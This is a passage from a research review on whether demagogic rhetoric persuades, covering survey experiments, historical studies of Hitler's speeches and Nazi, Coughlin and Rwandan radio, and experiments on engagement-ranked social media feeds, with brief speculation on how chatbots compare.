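These results count against the idea that audiences generally reward scapegoating. Willingness to share an article is also close to what platforms measure as engagement, and participants were less willing to share the scapegoating version. But the results have several limitations. Participants may have hidden their agreement with a message they knew was disreputable. The questions were about the economy, so a reader could have doubted the forecast and still come away blaming immigrants more. The source was an unknown foundation with no followers to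 mobilize. The effects on persuasion were also less consistent in separate analyses of each country.

In *Polarized Populists*, Nai and Maier (2025) studied affective polarization, or dislike of people who support the other party. In December 2019 they showed 1,081 Americans a mock newspaper report of a speech by an invented Republican named Paul Bauer. In one version Bauer promoted lower taxes for the car industry. In the others he attacked his Democratic opponent, sometimes calling him an "imbecile" and sometimes also dismissing him as a typical member of the Washington elite. Participants then rated how well words such as "honest", "selfish" and "mean" described Republicans and Democrats.

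Compared with the positive speech, attacks in general raised affective polarization by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale and uncivil attacks raised it by 0.09, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Attacks that were both uncivil and populist raised it by 0.21 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be a substantial effect for one newspaper article. However, the standard error was 0.10, so the result is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and the comparison involved only 354 people.

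Nai and Maier also estimated that a negative speech raised polarization by about 0.3 points among people with the strongest populist attitudes and lowered it among people with weak ones. Those with stronger populist attitudes also found the attacks somewhat funnier and fairer, but a high score on a questionnaire about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism predicted enjoyment of the attacks much better. Readers with high scores could be the enthusiastic minority whose responses push up engagement.

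Disliking the other party is very different from wanting to harm its members. *A populist incitement?* (2026) examines whether populism and attack rhetoric are linked to support for political violence, and describes its results as "not excessively strong".

### Following a leader

The speaker in all of these experiments was a stranger, whereas a demagogue has followers. To measure the effect of a leader's endorsement, researchers have to separate loyalty from conviction, which is difficult because the two usually lead people to the same position. For example, a Republican who favours a conservative policy may be following the party or a principle.

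Donald Trump had at various times both supported and opposed a range of controversial policies. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) could therefore tell some Republicans that he backed the liberal position on an issue and others that he backed the conservative one. Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard he supported. Even those who identified as conservative became more likely to endorse a liberal policy when they learned that Trump favoured it. BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?*, a summary from the researchers' university, describes people's policy positions as "quite malleable" in these circumstances.

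Trump isn't the only politician whose position matters. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* recounts a 2019 study by Hill and Huber, in which people who learned how the parties had voted on a bill in Congress moved towards the position of their own party's representatives. These cues contained no argument and no mention of an enemy.

In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether a leader's opposition makes arguments less effective. They used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. According to MIT Sloan (2023), the leader's position influenced people's attitudes but didn't cause them to ignore or discount opposing arguments.

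Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, explains that people treated a leader's cue and an argument as two separate pieces of evidence and combined them. Suppose an argument on its own raises support for a policy by 4 points and the leader's opposition lowers it by 6. Someone who encounters both should end up about 2 points below where they started. If loyalty had made people less receptive to the argument, it would have added less than 4 points and support would have fallen by more than 2. The pattern held across issues, demographic groups and types of cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, obtained the same main results, which also held up in several additional checks.

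This is encouraging for anyone who wants to argue against a demagogue. Outside the experiment, though, people rarely hear a leader's position without reasons for it. Sympathetic media supply justifications and talking points, and a demagogue may also tell followers that the opposing source is lying. Tappin and his colleagues did not reproduce either condition.

Other experiments have found conditions that weaken partisan cues. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes research by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which people relied less on these cues when they received clear information about a policy. Just encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference. In three other experiments, party supporters were less willing to follow their party once they learned that lobbyists and campaign donors had influenced its position. Supporters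 who treat an endorsement as evidence about a policy would be expected to react in both ways.

A leader can also change what supporters think of institutions. Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, showed Americans several statements in which Trump attacked the legitimacy of the 2020 presidential election. Among people who approved of Trump as president, the statements reduced trust in elections and increased belief that the election was rigged. They did not measurably change general support for political violence or belief in democracy. This experiment comes closer to demagogy than those on policy cues, because it used a real leader's alarming accusations and included his supporters in the audience.

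### Does the speaker matter more than the wording?

These results could mean that who is speaking, and to whom, matters more than how they phrase the message. Kollberg and colleagues found that the same populist argument helped with people who liked the candidate and hurt with people who didn't. Barber and Pope found that Trump's name alone could move conservatives in a liberal direction.

The experiments don't test this claim directly. Barber and Pope varied which position Trump endorsed, while Dai and Kustov varied the wording but used unknown candidates. Their effect sizes aren't comparable because the treatments and outcomes differed. A proper test would have a well-known leader and a stranger deliver the same message in plain and populist versions. If the populist version gained 5 points among the leader's supporters when the leader delivered it and nothing when the stranger did, the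 tactic's effect would depend on the speaker. If it gained 2 points in both cases, the leader's popularity would add to the effect of the wording without changing it. Kollberg and colleagues came closest to this design, but their respondents had no history with the candidate.

The evidence is also mixed on whether populist rhetoric works best on people with populist attitudes. Dai and Kustov found no difference between these people and others in how it affected their choice of candidate. In the British experiment, populist attitudes affected how people rated the speaker but not how far the argument changed their view of the issue. *Populism and Vote Choice* did find a difference for people-centrism, which added 8 points among respondents with strong populist attitudes and 4 among the rest. Agreeing with a populist worldview therefore seems to matter less for persuasion than liking the speaker,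 though it may matter more for votes.

A speaker's proposals matter at least as much as populist wording or leaders' cues. In the American experiments, policy positions had far larger effects than populist wording, and Tappin and his colleagues found that arguments did not lose persuasive force when a leader opposed them. On average, populist phrasing seems to add little to the effect of a message's content, and its effect seems to depend on whether the audience already likes the speaker.

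A chatbot speaking on its own behalf is in roughly the same position as the unknown candidate, unless its users have come to trust it. In that position, populist phrasing would probably help it little with most people and could lose it some goodwill. The same words in a politician's message to supporters, however, would reach people who already like the sender.

### What a single exposure leaves out

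Most of these experiments show people one message, or a handful, and question them immediately afterwards. A demagogue may address the same followers for years. Suppose that each weekly message moves opinion by *a* points, and that a fraction *d* of the accumulated effect survives until the next week. The total effect then settles at

a / (1 − d)

If each message adds 1 point and 20% of the effect survives, the total never exceeds 1.25 points. If 90% survives, it approaches 10. A single-exposure experiment estimates *a* but not *d*, so its result is consistent with either a trivial or a large long-run effect. Kollberg and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, assume that small effects accumulate. The effects may well do so, but listeners can also tire of a message, and outside a survey they hear replies to it.

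Survey experiments can also overstate a message's effect because researchers put it in front of participants, whereas most people skip most political messages. People who listen to a demagogue have often chosen to, and random assignment removes that choice. The average effect across participants can therefore be a poor guide to the effect on the demagogue's actual audience.

The researchers also decide what the message is about. In the British experiment, respondents gave their views on knife crime or foreign aid because the survey asked them to. A politician may gain more by making people think about immigration than by changing their opinion of it. Dai and Kustov suggest that Trump's success in 2016 may have owed more to his emphasis on immigration and his relatively moderate economic rhetoric than to his populist style. Their experiment couldn't test the effect of emphasis, since every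 candidate addressed the same subjects.

If blaming immigrants backfired in the 15-country experiment because participants considered it unacceptable, the result also depends on the norms of early 2017. The same message might no longer backfire if a leader made such talk respectable. A survey experiment is too short to change norms, so it measures only how people respond under existing ones.

Demagogues also build movements, whose followers may go to rallies, recruit neighbours and see how many others agree. Survey experiments miss these social effects because respondents answer alone. Kustov and Dai's effect on turnout, for example, excludes anyone a mobilized supporter brings along to vote. Researchers have looked for these slower, more social effects by comparing places that heard a demagogue's speeches or broadcasts with places that did not, but the effects of the wording, the leader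 and the movement are much harder to separate in historical data.

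## Historical evidence on the effects of demagogues' speeches and broadcasts

Historical records cover real demagogues, loyal followers and votes, but nobody assigned the speeches at random. Campaigns send their leaders where they expect crowds, and broadcasters build transmitters where the listeners are. If support then rises in those places, the speech may have caused the rise, or the campaign may have chosen places where it already expected support to grow. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to compare places that differed in their exposure to the speech but were otherwise alike.

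### Hitler's campaign speeches

Bavaria lifted its ban on Adolf Hitler's public speaking in March 1927. He made 455 public appearances between then and the election of March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. The Nazi Party's share of the vote grew from less than 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932, and many historians inferred that his speeches had helped to cause this. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tested that inference with election results from about 1,000 counties and boroughs.

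They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the Nazi share rose by 15 percentage points between two elections in the counties Hitler visited, and by 14.5 points in similar unvisited counties. The estimated effect of a visit is then half a point. Looking at changes removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as a long nationalist tradition, and subtracting the change in the unvisited counties removes whatever affected the whole country, such as unemployment. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the visits.

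To make that assumption more plausible, Selb and Munzert modelled how the party chose its venues. Hitler tended to speak in populous counties, in places where he had spoken before and where his propaganda chief Joseph Goebbels also spoke, and, once he began campaigning by plane in 1932, near airfields. Selb and Munzert then paired visited counties with unvisited ones that had a similar chance of a visit. A county counted as visited if its main town lay within 10 kilometres of a speech. They excluded counties just outside that radius from the comparison group because people there might have travelled to the rally or heard about it from neighbours.

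Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches were within one percentage point of the electorate in either direction, and hardly any were distinguishable from zero. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi Party made its greatest gains, it grew less in the counties Hitler visited than in matched counties he did not visit. The largest effect was on turnout, which fell by 2.4 percentage points around his early speeches, mostly hurting the Communists. Selb and Munzert connect this drop to the organized violence that accompanied Nazi events, so it probably reflects intimidation more than persuasion.

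The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932, when Hitler's speeches did win votes. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, limited the campaign to six days by emergency decree and made no public appearances himself. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances, as many as five in a day. *Hitler's campaign appearances had little effect on election results*, a press release from the Hertie School, Munzert's university, puts the gain at one to two percentage points in the counties around the venues. Hindenburg won by 53% to 37%, so an effect of that size could not have changed the result.

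Selb and Munzert suggest that the short, intense campaign left little time for the effect to fade or for opponents to offset it. This is plausible, but their direct test for fading, which counted only speeches made in the last few weeks before each election, was inconclusive.

The study measures what Hitler's presence added to everything else the Nazis were doing. Local speakers and leaflets could spread the same accusations in counties he never visited, and the comparison can't detect any effect that rhetoric had on the whole country. There is also no record of who attended. If a tenth of a county's voters heard a speech and a tenth of those changed their vote because of it, the county's result would move by one percentage point, about the limit of most of the estimates. The data are therefore strong evidence against the idea that Hitler's speeches swayed whole districts, but much weaker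 evidence against their having persuaded some of the audience.

### Radio and votes

Radio reached many more people than a rally could, and the physics of radio signals helps researchers work out who could hear it. In Germany, the content of broadcasts also changed abruptly. The state kept politics off the air until 1929, when it began broadcasting in favour of the government. Nazi politicians spoke on the radio only four times before Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In the five weeks from then to the March election, they gave 28 radio speeches, 16 of them by Hitler.

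In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) calculated each district's radio signal strength from the terrain and the transmitters' position and power. They compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with better and worse reception, controlling for region, population, distance to large cities and earlier voting. In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, reception made no detectable difference to the vote. In 1930 the Nazis gained less where reception was good, and in March 1933 they gained more. Reception was far from random because transmitters stood near cities, but a fixed difference between city and countryside can't easily explain why the relationship reversed when the content of the broadcasts changed.

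Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. They put the persuasion rate, the share of the audience that changed its behaviour because of what it heard, at 36.8% for the government's message against extremist parties in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' message in 1933. Both rates assume that four voters listened to each registered radio.

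On these numbers, the demagogues were the less persuasive broadcasters. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because they had only five weeks, they aimed their campaign at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio, and it is harder to talk people into voting for a party than out of it. Still, the result does not support the idea that demagogic content has a special advantage over ordinary political broadcasting once someone controls the radio. The March 1933 election was also barely free, with Communist leaders under arrest and Nazis attacking their opponents' meetings. This repression could explain the difference between districts only if it was heavier where reception was good.

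Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, had no government backing, but by the mid-1930s his weekly radio programme had about 30 million listeners. In 1933 he supported Franklin Roosevelt with the slogan "Roosevelt or Ruin". By 1936 he had changed it to "Roosevelt and Ruin" and was telling listeners that both international bankers and communists controlled the president.

Wang (2021), in *Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion*, examined whether Roosevelt did worse in 1936 in counties that received Coughlin's stations more clearly. Counties near a station may differ politically from those farther away, so Wang held constant the signal each county would have received over flat ground. The remaining variation comes from whether hills stood between the transmitter and the county, which has little to do with how people there would otherwise vote. Reception was unrelated to presidential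 election results from 1920 to 1932. Most of Coughlin's 1936 stations had also carried him in 1933, so he had not chosen them in order to attack Roosevelt.

An increase of one standard deviation in the strength of Coughlin's radio signal, a typical difference between counties, lowered Roosevelt's vote share by about 2.4 percentage points. Reception of national network stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect. Wang told the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that Coughlin's persuasion rate was about 28%, compared with about 11% for Fox News in an earlier study and 6% to 20% for news media in general.

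Most of the votes Roosevelt lost went to the Republicans, although Coughlin had co-founded his own party to run against both major parties. He seems to have been much better at turning listeners against an enemy than at making them follow him. The estimated loss to Roosevelt was still about 3 points in 1940 and again in 1944, when Coughlin had been off the air for four years. Roosevelt nevertheless won all three elections.

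### Hatred and violence

Demagogues may have more effect on whether people denounce neighbours or form mobs than on how they vote, because a small minority is enough for denunciations or a mob, while a candidate needs millions of votes.

Germany had no competitive elections after March 1933, so instead of votes, Adena and colleagues counted the Jews deported from each city before 1942, when deportations still depended largely on denunciations by other residents. They also counted the antisemitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21% more deportations and 22% more letters.

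The effects varied widely between cities. Where residents had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350, radio had roughly three times its average effect. In cities whose Jewish communities had not been attacked then, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. Radio also had larger effects in cities that had voted more heavily for an extreme nationalist party in 1924, which supports using the medieval attacks as a guide to opinion in the 1930s. If radio had only signalled to antisemites that they could act without punishment, it should not have reduced hostility in the less antisemitic cities, so at least some listeners must have changed their minds, in one direction or the other.

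The most extreme case is Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the Rwandan station that called Tutsis cockroaches and urged Hutus to exterminate them during the 1994 genocide, in which at least 500,000 Tutsis died. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills much as the Coughlin study used America's. It compares 1,065 villages with others in the same commune, where hills blocked RTLM's signal to some villages but not others. It measures participation in the violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted for it.

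Full coverage raised that number by 62% to 69% compared with no coverage. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, roughly 10% of the total, to the station. Reception of Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme, had no detectable effect, so access to radio alone doesn't explain the result. The broadcasts also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages. These spillovers account for about 16,000 militia participants, compared with 6,000 from listening in the village itself.

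Interviews with perpetrators are the main reason to doubt that radio was so important. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed more than 200 of them, and most said that radio was not the primary reason they had joined the attacks. This is consistent with the estimate that the station brought in 10% of perpetrators, since most would then have joined for other reasons. Also, a man whom a militia leader recruited at his door would not mention the broadcast that had persuaded the leader. Straus concluded that the station had catalysed some hardliners, who then recruited others in their communities.

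Prosecutions are also an imperfect record of who took part, because fewer witnesses survived where more people had died. But a separate household survey supports the main result. Women in villages with good reception had lost more of their children, particularly sons, whom the killers targeted more often.

Rhetoric's share of this effect is harder to determine. RTLM dehumanized Tutsis, but it also told Hutus that the government would not punish killers and that those who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was real, because militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. People who joined after hearing the station may have come to hate Tutsis, seen a chance to loot, or been afraid, and the estimate does not separate these motives.

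### What separates large effects from small ones

| Case | What else the audience could hear | Length of exposure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler's speeches, most elections | Rival parties and a largely hostile press | Usually one visit | About zero |
| Hitler's speeches, 1932 runoff | Hindenburg on the radio, but not in person | Six days | 1 to 2 points near the venues |
| German radio against extremists, 1930 | Nazi rallies and leaflets, but no Nazis on the air | About a year | Nazi vote 4.1 points lower |
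| Nazi radio, March 1933 | Almost no rivals on the air | Five weeks | Nazi vote 2.9 points higher |
| Coughlin against Roosevelt, 1936 | Other stations and speakers | Weekly, over several years | Roosevelt's vote 2.4 points lower for a typical difference in reception |
| RTLM, 1994 | Radio Rwanda and few newspapers | About three months | 10% of perpetrators |

The table can't rank the demagogues because the effects in its last column are in different units. Part of the contrast between "negligible" speeches and "persuasive" broadcasts also comes from the choice of denominator. The denominator of a persuasion rate is the people who listened, whereas the denominator in the study of Hitler's speeches is everyone in the county who could vote. If a speech persuaded its listeners at the same rate as Nazi radio, its measured effect would still be close to zero in a county where few people had gone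 to hear it. Reach therefore explains some of the difference before any other conditions are considered.

The German reversal is the best evidence that controlling the channel matters, because the content changed while the transmitters and most of the listeners stayed the same. But a demagogue doesn't need to control the whole medium. After CBS dropped Coughlin in 1931, he bought time from individual stations, and he went off the air only when a new industry code led almost all of them to refuse him.

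It is less clear how much the absence of rivals matters. Hitler's one successful week of speeches came when his opponent, Hindenburg, stayed at home, which is some evidence that it does. But Hindenburg was the only candidate the state allowed on the radio, so the campaign was less one-sided than it looks. Coughlin also did well despite having plenty of competition.

The evidence on repetition is similarly mixed. Coughlin spoke to the same people every week for years and had a high persuasion rate. But Selb and Munzert found no systematic difference between counties where Hitler spoke once, twice, or three or more times. Three speeches are very few compared with a weekly programme, so this is weak evidence against an effect of repetition.

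Of the conditions that make demagogues more persuasive, an audience already disposed to agree has the most consistent evidence behind it. Coughlin had larger effects among Catholics, and Nazi radio had larger effects in historically antisemitic cities and backfired in others. In the British survey experiment, populist arguments also worked best on people who already liked the speaker. But agreement helps win votes only up to a point, because committed Nazis would have voted for the party anyway. A sympathetic audience is probably more valuable to a demagogue who wants his listeners to do something beyond voting. For example, American cities with better reception of Coughlin in the late 1930s were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund.

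Six cases aren't enough to separate the effects of these conditions. In March 1933 the Nazis controlled the radio, silenced their rivals and ran the police at the same time, and in Rwanda the broadcasters had the army's support. Researchers have also tended to study famous demagogues, so those who broadcast for years without persuading many people are mostly missing from the record. This probably makes demagogic broadcasting look more effective than it is.

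### Which conditions an AI system could share

A widely used chatbot could reach as many people as radio did, and it could speak to the same person every day. Its users would mostly come for help with something other than politics. German radio listeners also tuned in mainly for sport, music and entertainment, and political news was a small part of the schedule. But a chatbot's user usually chooses the subject, so someone who never asks about politics might never receive a political message unless the company had built the system to raise politics unprompted.

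A company controls its chatbot's output at least as completely as a broadcaster controls a station, but it doesn't control the alternatives. As long as several companies compete, a user who distrusts one answer can ask another chatbot, read a newspaper or talk to a friend. That puts the company in a position closer to Coughlin's than to that of the Nazis in 1933. This would change if a government decided what every chatbot in its country could say about politics. Within a single conversation there is no rival, but the user can object or ask for the other side's case, which a radio listener could not do. Whether this protects people depends on how often they do it and how honest the chatbot's replies are.

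Chatbots' greatest advantage over radio could be finding a sympathetic audience. Nazi radio broadcast the same message to everyone, which lost the Nazis support in cities that disliked it. A chatbot can infer a user's views from the conversation and could attack a minority only when the user is likely to welcome it, avoiding most of the backlash. But telling people what they already believe would still win few new votes.

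The conditions behind the Rwandan violence are much harder to reproduce. RTLM could credibly promise impunity because the government and the army backed it, and militias were ready to organize those who responded. A commercial chatbot has no such state backing or militias. Broadcasting may also have helped people act together. Militia violence rose sharply only in villages where most of the population could receive the station, although the estimates are imprecise. One possible reason is that listeners knew their neighbours had heard the same call. A user talking privately with a chatbot would not know whether others had received the same message.

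A private conversation could still have public consequences if the user passes the message on. Most of RTLM's effect on the militias came through spillovers between villages, probably because a few of the listeners it persuaded recruited others. If a chatbot radicalized a similarly small number of organizers, a study that measured only the average change in its users' opinions could find almost no change and miss the harm.

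## What engagement-based ranking selects on social media

Social media feeds are the longest-running case of engagement optimization applied to political messages. People write the posts, and an algorithm ranks them for each user. If demagogic tactics reliably attract engagement, posts that use them should already rank higher.

### How a feed ranks posts

The best-documented feed is the default one on X, formerly Twitter, because the company publishes much of its code. In the version that X (2026) released in May, the system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts by strangers that it expects to interest them. A model adapted from the chatbot Grok then examines what the user has liked, replied to and shared before, and predicts how likely they are to take various actions on each post. A formula combines the predictions:

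score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability)

The highest-scoring posts go to the top. Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones.

X published the working weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a company blog's reading of the code, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular user will take that action, so one report doesn't cancel 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to matter.

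Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a plain post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. If only those two actions count, the post scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.05. A post that insults the other party might have a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, which gives 0.115. It ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it. X's description lists no separate term for angry replies. But if the user also has a 3 in 10,000 chance of reporting the insulting post, its score falls to about 0.045 and the plain post ranks higher.

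Unlike a simple count of engagement, X's formula subtracts points from a post when a user is predicted to actively object to it. But a user who dislikes the post and scrolls past barely lowers its score, and one who writes an indignant reply raises it.

Replies have counted for more than likes in the ranking on X, formerly Twitter, for years. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* cites a reading of the 2023 code in which a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet. X may now be trying to limit the incentive this creates to provoke replies. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, examined the December 2026 code and found labels for posts that push people to reply. X says predicted replies to those posts don't count towards their ranking. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was in force, because one setting isn't public. Even if the rule is in force, an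 insult that provokes replies without asking for them may escape the label.

### Why shares don't show persuasion

The idea that engagement favours hostility came largely from studies that counted shares. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress. Users shared posts about the political out-group roughly twice as often as posts about the in-group. Out-group language also predicted sharing better than emotional language did.

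Brady and colleagues (2017) studied about 560,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and reported that each additional word expressing both a moral judgement and an emotion was associated with about 20% more retweets. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that later attempts to replicate this kind of finding had mixed results.

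Neither study shows that hostile posts persuade anyone, since a user who shares an attack on the other party probably disliked that party already. If a senator's attacks get 2,000 shares each and her other posts get 1,000, the whole difference could come from loyal supporters.

Share counts also can't isolate the algorithm's effect. Hostile posts may do well because people choose to follow hostile accounts, or because politicians attack their opponents on days when something important has happened. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, describe the same problem in headline research, where correlational data don't show why negative and identity-based language draws engagement.

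### What the algorithm adds, and what users want

Milli and colleagues separated the algorithm's choices from the users' own. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more hostility to a political out-group, by 0.24 standard deviations, and more anger, by 0.47 (0.75 among political tweets). After reading them, readers felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets showed the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on how partisan readers interpreted them.

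Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they liked the algorithm's selection very slightly more than the chronological one. But they valued its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological ones, even though Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

Milli and colleagues then constructed a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's feed. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from a reduction in attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

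This suggests that training a model on approval instead of engagement may not prevent scapegoating, since people may approve of attacks on their opponents. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, and engagement ranking had chosen half of them. More encouragingly, when Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, out-group hostility fell a great deal. Many participants apparently accepted hostile tweets without preferring them.

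A later study found a similar gap between what people engage with and what they value. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 715 X users a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They then compared the posts in each user's algorithmic feed with those from accounts the user followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values than posts that fitted them, because users engaged more with content they disagreed with.

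The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished content that draws engagement from content that an ideal feed would prioritize. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when users ranked posts by values they had chosen, the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

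A feed can hold users' attention by offending them with their opponents' posts. This differs somewhat from what a demagogue does, because it may increase hostility between the two sides without winning any support for the people who wrote the posts.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Milli and colleagues measured how people felt immediately after reading each tweet. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered the feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 to learn whether a feed changes feelings toward the other party more generally (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*).

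Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude and partisan animosity, including support for political violence, distrust and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. They made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. After three days with no changes, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added about 11 a day for another, for a week. Each group had its own control group. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that the extension deleted nothing, so people could still find the demoted posts by scrolling.

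Participants rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts finished 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more finished 2.5 points cooler. The confidence intervals run from just above zero to more than 4 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale while participants used the feed, but the differences were no longer detectable in the survey afterwards. An outside researcher told Makin in Scientific American that it is unclear whether the effect on warmth lasts.

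Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, and hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. This seems to conflict with the studies of sharing. One possible explanation is that X's algorithm had already selected the posts being compared. If it shows a hostile post only when it predicts about as much engagement as for the moderate posts around it, the posts users see will perform similarly, even if hostility helped some of them get selected. The experiment also couldn't rule out a modest advantage for hostile posts. People who saw additional hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in their control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

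*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether platforms could reduce hostility for longer without losing users. For six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used either their normal feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. One also demoted insults and outrage, and another added posts from credible news sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points out of 100.

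The alternatives reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. Stray and colleagues also cite an earlier field experiment in which toxic content increased engagement. The effect of removing hostility on engagement therefore seems to depend on the platform and on what replaces it. Participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences with the altered feeds.

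### Switching the algorithm on and off

X's algorithmic feed differs from a chronological feed in many ways besides hostility. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the combined effect of these differences by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

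Switching the algorithm on made people more conservative on several issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. These shifts seemed to come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views barely changed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switching it on nor switching it off affected party identification or affective polarization.

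Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. The algorithm also showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations, 27% more from political activists and 20% more with a conservative slant. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Its influence can persist in a chronological feed because users tend to keep following such accounts after they switch the algorithm off.

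An expert comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that X's algorithm can acquire a political slant without anyone programming it in. Populist and right-wing politicians get a disproportionate share of interactions through insults, emotional content and disinformation, and a model trained on those interactions learns to promote them. This is plausible, especially since an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. But Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account, not by demagogic tactics, and a conservative or activist post need not use such tactics. Their experiment is good evidence that engagement ranking can change political views, but only weak evidence that it does so by promoting demagogy.

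Engagement ranking may also help a few leaders dominate. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a feed without algorithmic curation and finds that users engage less overall but spread their engagement more evenly across the leaders they already follow. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2026) found in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court* that Twitter's actual algorithm gave less exposure to established verified accounts, such as businesses and government officials, than to unverified accounts or those that had paid for verification.

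### Why Meta's experiments found so little

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. In other experiments, they reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. The chronological feeds substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement. But none of these changes detectably affected polarization or other political attitudes, according to results published in 2023.

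| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Hostility to the other party | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 election | Algorithm off | Up to three months | No detectable change | Lower |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | Seven weeks | No detectable change | No clear change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | Seven weeks | No detectable change | Higher |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or up | One week | About 2 points lower or higher | No detectable change |
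| Stray and colleagues | Five less divisive rankings | Six months | Party gap 1.5 points smaller | Down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X |

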